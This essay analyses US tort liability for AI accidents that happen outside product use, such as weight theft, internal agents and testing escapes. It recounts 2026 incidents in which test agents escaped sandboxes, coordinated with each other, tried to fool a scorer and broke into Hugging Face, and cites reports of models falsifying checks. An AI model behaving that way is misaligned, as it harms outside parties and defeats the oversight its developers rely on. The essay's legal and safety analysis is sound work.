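# Legal liability for catastrophic AI accidents outside product use

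## Accident law and how AI models are made

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models can injure people who have never bought or used one. Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains a model and controls it before any release, runs an AI agent only inside the company. The agent, a model equipped to carry out tasks on a computer by itself, disables part of a power grid, though nobody intended it to. Food spoils, shops close, and a patient dies at home when a ventilator stops. The patient's family, the shopkeepers and the grid's operator bear the losses first. In the United States, whether the developer is liable for those losses depends mainly on tort law, which deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

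We call this invented example the internal-agent case. It is a non-product accident, meaning unintended harm that arises from making, testing, storing or internally using a model. This includes harm caused by a thief who got in because of poor security. Product harm comes from an AI system that a company has sold or commercially distributed. Either kind of harm is catastrophic if it involves mass death or injury, or losses so large that the responsible company may be unable to pay them.

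### What tort law does

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg, for example, has probably committed a tort. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company she blames (the defendant) and collects damages if she wins. Someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner that amount. Courts can also award money for pain and suffering and, in egregious cases, punitive damages, although statutes and the Constitution limit the amounts.

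Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to spend money on safety beforehand. Because no payment can bring back the dead, this deterrent effect matters a good deal for a technology that might kill many people at once.

Tort law in the United States varies by state. Judges in each state made most of the rules case by case, and state legislatures and Congress have since changed parts of them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) therefore expect that different states could treat AI developers quite differently, as they have done with gun manufacturers sued over mass shootings.

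These bodies of law all have a wide reach. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, even without a contract. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the family in the internal-agent case need not have been the developer's customers. They also do not have to wait for a legislature to pass a law about AI. As Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the common law of torts (the part that judges have made) covers new technologies automatically, before any statute mentions them.

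Accident law may cover a case without making its result predictable. State and federal courts have only recently begun to hear the first sizeable group of tort suits about general-purpose models, and the suits that Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots already in public use. A judge hearing the internal-agent case would have to reason largely from older accident cases.

### Negligence and the alternatives to it

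Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is the usual example. Lawyers divide the claim into elements, and the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove every one of them:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take care towards the plaintiff. Motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers. Doctors owe their patients the standard of care that prevails in the medical profession.
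- Breach: the defendant failed to meet that obligation. The family in the internal-agent case might show that the developer gave the agent passwords it had no need of, or that staff ignored an alarm.
- Factual cause: the harm would not have happened but for the breach. If the agent would have reached the grid's controls without the passwords, a claim that rests on the passwords fails.
- Proximate cause: the connection between breach and harm is direct enough, as a matter of public policy, for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Typically this confines liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.
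- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that courts recognise. Death, injury and broken property qualify. Courts are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property, such as the takings of a shop that had to close during the blackout.

A developer that took reasonable care wins a negligence suit even if someone died. This has made negligence unpopular with scholars of AI liability, and by Ramakrishnan's count most of them have wanted to replace it wholly or largely. He defends it, with qualifications, and notes that it is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

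Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour pays in both cases, whatever precautions he took. Courts apply strict liability only to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done with care. If training or running a powerful model were on the list, a victim's family would not have to prove that the developer was careless, for example with passwords and alarms.

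Products liability is the set of special rules for sellers and distributors of defective products. If a developer sells a model to a hospital and the model recommends a fatal dose (the hospital case), the strict form of these rules would require the patient's family to show that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the death. They would not have to show carelessness. The label "strict" is only partly accurate, because Van der Merwe and colleagues describe products liability as a mixture that varies from state to state, with some tests that closely resemble negligence. The rules also generally require a sale or commercial distribution, which the internal-agent case lacks.

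Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If an employee carelessly crashes the company car on company business, the employer is liable, even if it hired and trained her carefully. The employer usually isn't liable if she crashes on a private errand. Some scholars propose treating AI agents similarly, with the developer in the employer's place. But the doctrine requires that someone committed a wrong, and a model is not a legal person who can commit a tort.

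### Training and capability enhancement

Which of these rules can apply depends on what the developer was doing with the model when the harm occurred. Most of the powerful AI systems now in use are built on foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and which can serve many purposes. A foundation model is a mathematical function that uses an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

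Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a learning algorithm sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights start more or less at random. The algorithm gives the model a fragment of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. Developers repeat this over much of the text on the internet. The resulting baseline model only predicts what comes next in a sequence, and it is largely opaque even to the engineers who made it. A plaintiff's expert will rarely be able to point to a faulty line of code, so evidence of carelessness has to come from what people at the company did, such as which tests they ran or skipped and what access they granted.

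The developer controls the model during training, which usually runs on the servers of a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Few outsiders are in danger at this stage, because a program that only completes text has few ways to reach them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that the risk starts here, because a model may acquire capabilities in training that would later enable it to deceive people or get around safety measures.

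Developers then improve the baseline model. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models supply examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model on them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Since about 2025, developers have relied heavily on a version that uses problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way learn to produce long chains of intermediate reasoning because this raises their success rate, and they improve again when the developer lets them compute for longer before answering. Developers can also use these techniques to discourage behaviour such as giving advice on making weapons.

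Access to tools is the addition that matters most for accident law. Developers add software around a model and can connect it to a web browser, a computer terminal, or a mouse and keyboard. The model's mistakes can then affect someone's computer. The developer still decides which connections to allow, but the people at risk include anyone whose systems the model can reach.

### Testing and storage

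Before release, and often during training, developers test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some tests are dangerous by design, because the only way to learn whether a model can write an effective computer worm is to have it try. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a worm, which escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. They think the developer would plausibly be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan recounts a similar incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test and hacked into another company's database.

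Testing is also a limited precaution. A little extra training or software can considerably improve a model's performance on a task, and people may find the best ways to draw out a capability only after the model is public. A developer can therefore test in good faith and still underestimate what the model can do.

All this time the weights are stored on computers, where insiders, criminals and hostile states may try to steal them. Thieves could copy poorly guarded weights and use them in an attack that kills many people. Until the theft, the developer alone decides who may use the model and with what safeguards, but it has no control over the stolen copy. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can train away the built-in refusals, and the thief chooses whom to attack. Ramakrishnan argues that courts must give this risk at least as much weight as the risk from models that companies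 release on purpose.

### Internal deployment

A developer can also use its own model inside the company without giving outsiders access, which is called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on governing this practice, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them. Ramakrishnan explains that the main goal is to improve AI research by having models help build the next models, and that many developers eventually want to automate the process entirely. Developers also use models to test and monitor other models, and he raises the possibility that a developer might use one to trade on the financial markets.

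Internal use may last a long time, as Kierans and colleagues warn, and a developer is free never to release a model. The internal version may be configured differently from the public one and have wider permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also describes a difference in oversight. When a public model misbehaves, users notice and complain, and companies often respond. A model used only inside the company has no public users to do this, and most current regulation ties its duties to external release.

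Only the developer controls the model at this stage. No customer has modified it and no outside user is giving it instructions, so the developer cannot blame either of them for an accident. The people at risk are employees and, if the agent can reach the internet, outsiders like the family in the internal-agent case, who may not know that the agent exists.

The likelihood of such an accident is disputed. In artificial experiments, models have resorted to blackmail and attempted murder, but researchers disagree about what those results mean. Reports from real work are less dramatic but harder to dismiss. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which companies described models that got around constraints, falsified checks on their own work and falsely told users that tasks were finished. None of this amounts to a blackout, but the internal-agent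 case requires an agent of this kind, one that gets around a constraint to finish a task.

### Release

Most leading developers choose closed release, in which they keep the model's weights and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software sends it requests. The developer can monitor for suspicious requests, require proof of a user's age or profession, correct flaws and cut off customers who misuse the service. Outside companies can often adapt the model for their own purposes, but only through the API, and the developer can withdraw their access. These controls are imperfect because users find prompts that bypass the model's safeguards. Once a model is released, the public is at risk from both its errors and its users.

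Structured release gives different people different degrees of access. Trusted researchers might receive the weights, for example, while everyone else uses the model through a website. Staged release spreads access over time. Operators of critical infrastructure might get a model with strong hacking skills early enough to repair their systems before the public can use it. Anthropic did something similar with a powerful model in 2026. Early recipients add another point at which the model can be controlled, but it can also leak from them.

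In an open release, the developer posts a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. This lets outside researchers study how models work in ways that are impossible without the weights, and it may also keep a few large companies from dominating the market. But the developer permanently gives up control of the copies. It cannot monitor them, or recall them if it later finds a dangerous flaw, and anyone who has one may harm other people with it, by accident or on purpose. Because developers often charge nothing for the weights, open release may fall outside rules written for sellers.

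## Which harms come from a product and which do not

Judges deciding whether a company is liable for a defective product often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published this summary of state law in 1998. Courts don't have to follow it, and some states still use the Institute's 1965 version. Under section 1, a business that sells or otherwise distributes products is liable for harm to people or property caused by a defect in a product it supplied.

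An AI accident falls under section 1 only if the model, or the application built around it, is a product and the developer sold or distributed it. So far courts have mainly considered whether software is a product, because the lawsuits concern phone applications and chatbots that the public uses. Even if a court accepted that every AI model is a product, a victim could still lose her products claim if the developer never sold or distributed the model that hurt her.

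### Three kinds of defect

A plaintiff can sue over a manufacturing, design or warning defect. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) explains how courts came to treat the three differently.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, as when a Coca-Cola bottle explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The maker pays even if it inspected its bottles carefully. In the hospital case, the equivalent might be a copy of the model that became corrupted during installation and gave different doses from the version the developer had tested.
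- A design defect is a fault in the blueprint, so every copy has it. Most courts ask the jury to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement's own test is harder to meet, because the plaintiff has to point to a safer design that would have kept the benefits. The patient's family might blame standing instructions that told the model to give one confident figure even when it had too little information.
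- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that isn't obvious. The developer might have known that the model was unreliable on children's doses and kept quiet about it.

Manufacturing defects carry truly strict liability. With designs and warnings, most courts ask whether the company's choice was reasonable.

The word "design" also fits a model's weights poorly, because no engineer chose them. Ramakrishnan accepts that a jury could sensibly treat the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) as part of the design. He sees more difficulty when a developer misses a dangerous tendency because it tested too little. If the judge then tells the jury to compare alternative designs, the jurors may overlook the plaintiff's actual complaint about inadequate testing. Supporters of products liability reply that a developer's choices about training data and tests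 can still be evidence of a defect.

### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. When mushroom hunters became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the book's contents were thought and expression. But other courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey mentions an AI system that put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and it is unclear whether its answer was more like the book or the chart.

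*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision on chatbots. Megan Garcia's teenage son killed himself after conversations with characters on Character.AI, an application that lets users talk to invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. It treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the application, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore complain that the application did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The ruling offered less support for complaints about what the characters told her son.

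The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. It had therefore not found that Character.AI was defective. The National Law Review noted that the court declined in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. The parties later settled, and no higher court reviewed the decision.

The court's wording in *Garcia* is narrower than Ramakrishnan's description of the case as holding that chatbots are products, and it does not settle whether model weights would be a product without an application around them. But the court let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its language models into Character.AI. A developer could therefore face a products claim over its model even if another company sold the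 finished application.

In *Ameer v. Lyft, Inc.* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals reached a similar result about a ride-hailing application. Andrew Ameer was driving for Lyft in St. Louis in September 2020 when, according to his mother's lawsuit, minors ordered a ride under a false name and one of them shot him in a carjacking. She blamed the application for not verifying passengers' identities, as she said it did in other states. The trial judge dismissed her suit, but the appeals court revived it. The court held that a ride-hailing application is a product if it is similar enough to a tangible one. The plaintiff must also allege that a defect in the application caused the death, rather than the company's services or another part of its business. Judge Torbitzky dissented on this last point and criticised the finding that the fault behind Ameer's death lay in the application, according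 to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025).

Other courts have disagreed about whether ride-hailing applications are products. The Missouri Court of Appeals listed federal rulings under the laws of Kansas, California and Texas that treated the applications as products, and state trial court rulings in Illinois and California that did not. Two Florida rulings on the Lyft application, issued about a month apart in 2022, reached opposite conclusions.

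The social-media cases in California conflict too. In October 2023 a state court held that social-media platforms are not products. It thought that products liability presupposes something static, and users have different experiences on a platform even though it runs on a common algorithm. The court still let the plaintiffs' negligence claims proceed. That same year, a federal judge in California considered each challenged feature separately, asking whether it resembled tangible property or free expression, and allowed products claims over some of the features. Her method is close to the one in *Garcia*. A court applying it to a model that mostly produces text would have to separate complaints about the software from complaints about the words.

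Pending suits may bring further rulings on chatbots. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight suits discussed in the original request concern deaths. The proceeding's name does not establish whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026 a federal court let a suit over a murder and suicide continue, also without deciding that question. OpenAI had argued that the case should give way to a similar one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

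The companies dispute the product label. Google argued in May 2026 that products liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued partly that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Emily Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). Plaintiffs often prepare to lose on this point. Florida's attorney general claimed both strict liability and negligence when he sued OpenAI in June, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The negligence claim does not depend on calling ChatGPT a product.

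### Sharkey's case for the product label

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts should stop asking whether software is tangible. The Restatement lets them consider the policies behind strict liability instead in doubtful cases, and she believes those policies favour treating AI as a product.

Sharkey's argument is partly historical. In the nineteenth century, people could generally sue over a dangerous product only if they had a contract with its seller. Cars then endangered drivers and pedestrians on a new scale, and in *MacPherson v. Buick* a New York court let injured people sue a careless manufacturer with whom they had no contract. Later, under mass production, consumers could not inspect how factories made their goods. Courts responded with strict liability, under which victims did not have to prove what had gone wrong on the assembly line. Sharkey sees AI as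 the next technology in this sequence because a developer supplies the same underlying code to a huge number of people, so one flaw can injure many of them.

She also asks who could prevent the accident most cheaply. A developer can usually test and correct a model for less than it would cost users to protect themselves, and it can spread the cost of injuries through insurance or higher prices. Lawsuits would give it a reason to keep looking for dangers after release, as they do for drug companies. Regulators review a drug before sale, but some risks appear only when a much larger and more varied population takes it, and the threat of a suit encourages the manufacturer to look for them.

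Sharkey's approach would not cover everything a developer sells, because she distinguishes mass-market software from software made for one customer, which is more like a service. Her example of the second kind is an agent trained on a particular law firm's documents to imitate that firm's work. In the hospital case, if the developer had adapted its model to one hospital's records and procedures, it might persuade a court that it had supplied a custom service. The patient's family would then have to prove carelessness.

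Legislatures could settle whether software counts as a product without waiting for the courts. The proposed AI LEAD Act would do this in the United States, and the new Product Liability Directive does it in the European Union.

Most non-product accidents would remain outside products liability even if courts accepted Sharkey's argument or the plaintiffs won the chatbot suits. As she describes the system, a company faces liability after a product it has released hurts someone, and this prospect encourages the company to test before launch. An accident during that testing happens before the product reaches the market, so it falls outside the system she describes.

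### Whether the developer sold or distributed the model

Ramakrishnan sets aside the dispute about software and supposes that AI models can be products. He then describes several accidents in which products liability would probably fail anyway.

In one example, a developer protects a model's weights poorly, and an insider steals them and uses the model to kill many people. The developer has neither sold nor distributed the model, so products liability does not apply. The victims could sue for negligence, although courts sometimes limit a company's duty to guard against other people's crimes.

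Ramakrishnan reaches the same conclusion about weights in transit, because delivering a model for a safety test is not commercial distribution. In his example, a developer sends a model to a government agency for classified safety testing without taking reasonable precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it and uses it to kill people. To show that weights are sometimes delivered physically, he cites a report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. That delivery was for the laboratory's own use, so a court might treat it differently from a delivery for testing.

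Private access works much like a transfer. Suppose a developer considers its newest model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted organisation to test the model's capabilities. Someone inside the organisation steals the copy and misuses it. Proper checks would have revealed that the organisation was compromised. The developer may well have been negligent in choosing that organisation, but it still did not distribute the model commercially.

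It is less certain whether products liability covers a model whose weights are freely available. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads such a model, and it induces him to harm himself because the developer had not properly tested it for that tendency. Whether products liability applies may depend on why the developer released the weights. A company sometimes gives one thing away to increase demand for something else it sells. Section 20 of the Restatement counts a business as a distributor if it provides products to promote their use or some other commercial activity, so such a release arguably falls within products liability. If the developer had no commercial motive, Ramakrishnan thinks products liability almost certainly does not apply.

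His example of internal deployment is close to ordinary commerce. A developer keeps a model to itself but uses it as a sales agent on public message boards, where it tries to sell access to the company's other chatbots. The agent encourages one man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The company hoped to make money from the agent's conversations with the public, but it offered only the other chatbots for sale. Since nobody bought or received the agent, the injured brother would have to sue for negligence.

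Weil makes the same point about the scope of products liability, even though he wants strict liability for some AI accidents.

Courts might try to close the gap by defining "distribution" more broadly. They have already extended strict products liability to businesses that lease or lend goods, but those businesses still handed goods to other people for commercial reasons. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers has handed over nothing, so a court would have to drop the distribution requirement altogether.

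A wider definition of distribution could also cover people whom few would want to hold liable. Everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable, including retailers and others who did not make it. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts an application built on it online, where the model gives dangerous information to a suicidal user. If a developer's non-commercial release counted as distribution, the hobbyist's would seem to count too. Courts could create an exception for hobbyists, but he expects that a series of such exceptions would make the law harder to predict.

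### Sorting the three cases

In the theft case, thieves copy a developer's poorly guarded weights and use the model in an attack that kills many people. The table compares this case with the hospital and internal-agent cases.

| Case | Kind of harm | Framework | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Product harm | Products liability, if the court accepts that the model is a product; negligence as well | The developer sold the model to the hospital, and the flaw was in what it sold |
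| Theft | Non-product accident | Mainly negligence | The thieves took the weights from storage; the developer did not supply them to anyone |
| Internal agent | Non-product accident | Mainly negligence | The developer ran the agent itself and did not supply it to anyone |

In the hospital case, the family can sue under either framework or both. The victims in the theft and internal-agent cases have no such choice unless a court extends vicarious liability or the rules on abnormally dangerous activities to AI developers. Ramakrishnan concludes that without such a fairly bold change, negligence is the only part of tort law that applies to all his examples.

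### Borderline cases

Whether a harm comes from a product depends on how the model reached the victim, not on when the developer made the mistake. Suppose a hospital buys a model that gives a patient a fatal dose because of a training error made a year before the sale. The harm still comes from a product. The patient's family must show that the product was defective when the developer sold it, and a training flaw meets that condition if the model still has it at the time of sale. If the same flaw had instead caused the model to damage an outside company's computers during a test before release, the harm would not have come from a product.

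A developer may also sell a model to the public while its own staff use another copy. If the staff's copy disables the power grid, the victims could argue that the harm came from a product, because the company sells the same model with the same defect to customers. Their argument would be stronger than if the model were secret. But the copy that injured them never went to a customer, so their injury did not result from a sale. This is probably still a non-product accident, although a court could find the distinction artificial.

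A free download can be a product. In a case about the Lyft application, which drivers and passengers downloaded, the Missouri Court of Appeals explained that an item need not be sold if the company puts it into the stream of commerce by other means. The judges emphasised that Lyft profited from the application and had created demand for it. A developer that gives away a chatbot to attract paying subscribers is in a similar position. A university that posts model weights only for other researchers to study has a much better argument that it is not a commercial distributor.

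Pilots and tests can look alike, because in both an organisation tries out a model before its general release. In a pilot, a hospital might use the model on real patients for a month, without charge, before deciding whether to buy it. Section 20 of the Restatement probably covers this pilot, because the developer is promoting its product to a customer. In a contractor's test, the developer might pay a security firm to find out whether the model can break into computers. If the model escapes from the firm's network and damages a stranger's systems, this is probably a non-product accident, because the firm was providing a service to the developer and was not a customer for the model.

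Some arrangements would combine product use with testing. An electricity company might receive a model before its release, use it to repair weaknesses in its own network, and report faults to the developer. If an accident happened, a judge would want to know who paid whom, what the contract allowed, and whether the model was doing the company's ordinary work at the time.

Ramakrishnan adds a harder example, in which a developer sells several chatbots and uses a separate internal model to monitor them for misuse. The monitor fails to detect a customer using a chatbot to attack critical infrastructure. If the monitor is a component of the chatbot, its failure could be a product defect. But he thinks calling the monitor a component would be strained if it runs on separate equipment, sends nothing back to the chatbots and also reviews models used only inside the company. The developer's exposure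 to a products claim could then depend on how its engineers arranged the monitoring, which has little to do with how dangerous the failure was. In a negligence suit, the court could simply ask whether the monitoring was reasonable.

### Products liability and bystanders

An injury to a bystander, someone who neither bought nor used the system, is different from an injury outside product use. Products liability often protects bystanders. Sharkey notes that after *MacPherson* even a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer of a defective car, and courts in California and Florida later extended strict products liability to bystanders.

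If defective brakes cause a customer's new car to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian can bring a products claim against the manufacturer, even though she bought nothing. If an engineer is driving an unsold prototype on a public road when its brakes fail in the same way, she would ordinarily have to show that the engineer or the company was careless, even if her injuries are identical, because the manufacturer has not yet sold or distributed the car.

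The patient in the hospital case is like the first pedestrian because the hospital bought the model and the patient may not have known it existed. The suits over the Florida State University shooting also concern a product already in public use, even though another person's crime was the immediate cause of the injuries. The victims in the theft and internal-agent cases are also bystanders, but they cannot rely on a sale or distribution.

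Bystanders can still have a weaker products claim, because some tests for defects focus on what consumers expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of fertiliser that the bombers had allegedly used as an explosive. A federal appeals court rejected their products claim in 1998, partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the relevant expectations were those of the people in danger. Victims of a crime committed with a publicly sold AI model could face the same obstacle, even though the sale brings their case within products liability.

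## Why accidents outside product use may come from carelessness

Victims in the theft and internal-agent cases will mostly have to sue for negligence, so they will get no compensation if the developer took reasonable care. But there are reasons to expect carelessness to cause a substantial share of non-product accidents. The developer controls an unreleased model, and outsiders can rarely see how well it guards that model. The developer also gains from working fast, while strangers bear much of the risk.

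Here, an accident comes from carelessness if the developer did not take an affordable, well-known precaution that would probably have prevented it. Courts apply their own test for breach of duty, so an omission that looks careless may not lead to liability.

### The argument from control and incentives

Before release, the developer chooses which computers a model runs on, which tools and passwords it has, which tasks it attempts and who watches it. If a precaution is missing, the developer or one of its contractors left it out. But a model can still do something unexpected in a setting that its developer arranged carefully.

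Developers also know the main precautions. They can isolate a model in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. They can monitor it, for instance by having a second model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They can guard the weights against theft and limit an agent's access to what its task requires. Much of this is older than language models. In its August 2026 technical report on its agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI counts limited access, separated networks and strong authentication among the fundamentals of computer security.

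These precautions take time and money. A sealed model cannot download software it needs for a task, monitoring uses expensive computing power, and staff have to wait while someone checks the settings. A seller can recover some of these costs if its buyers value safety. A hospital, for example, can ask how a developer tested a model and buy from a competitor if the answer is poor. But test environments have no buyers to demand safety, and the people an unsafe one endangers usually don't know it exists.

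Outside experts have had limited means of checking developers' safety practices. Kierans and colleagues describe these practices as highly opaque, which leaves most of the checking to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the company's own internal document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. Anthropic has since become more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff and agreed that METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

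Competition gives developers a reason to skimp on precautions that nobody sees. Suppose that sealing a test environment properly would delay a new model by a week and cost the developer $2 million. Sealing it would prevent an expected $10 million of harm, of which $1 million would fall on the developer and $9 million on strangers. Society would gain $8 million overall, but the developer would lose $1 million unless it expected to pay for the strangers' losses. The prospect of a lawsuit can correct this incentive, but less reliably if the harm could exceed the developer's total assets.

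A developer has its own reasons to be careful. An accident can damage its reputation, interrupt its research or harm its computers, and many of its staff may want to avoid hurting anyone. The incentive to hurry therefore makes omissions more likely, but not certain.

If this is right, developers will leave out some worthwhile precautions, few outsiders will notice in time, and some of the omissions will cause accidents. Something similar happened in Japan's nuclear industry, which was regulated much more closely than AI is. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while everyone complied with the formal procedures. Still, reasoning about incentives cannot show how often AI accidents result from missing precautions. That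 requires evidence from actual accidents, and the first well-documented ones happened in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents responsible used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

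The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they misused it to contact one another and eventually the outside world. OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, as the table shows.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training left notes for one another on the package service and gained forbidden internet access | An internal team noticed both in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not grasp their significance |
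| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alarm; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity made the service crash | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down, withdrew the agents' credentials and made repairs; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
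| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A new alarm led OpenAI to stop the test, connect its agents to Hugging Face and disclose their role |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

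The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live platform. They also copied four private code repositories, took some internal data and obtained passwords to production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents used an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, as a base for the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

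OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. It concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the events in training and the company's own response. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

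Even on that account, the company missed several chances to prevent the break-in. By June 27 its responders knew that agents in ExploitGym were exchanging messages and using the package service to probe the network. Stopping the run would have delayed a test. On July 5 the responders learned that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and two days later the tests were running again. The repairs closed the weaknesses that OpenAI knew about, but nobody had worked out what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

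Monitoring is the clearest omission. Before the accident, OpenAI was already checking the chains of thought of agents that its staff used for coding, so it knew of this precaution, but it paid much less attention to agents in research and testing. The company now believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate about its own system after studying the accident, so it may be too optimistic.

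The test itself was also defective. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not finish a task honestly had more reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI could have removed these tasks or told the agents to report that they were stuck.

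Some evidence also favors OpenAI. The agents got out in July through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, so ordinary maintenance would not have fixed them. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, disconnected the research environment from the internet and removed its package service. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since added separate layers of isolation, so that one failure should no longer open a route to the outside, and is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which a model has tools. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A rule like this would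 probably have stopped the June 27 run.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find similar accidents of its own. On July 23 Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and within a day found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains how models in six of those runs gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

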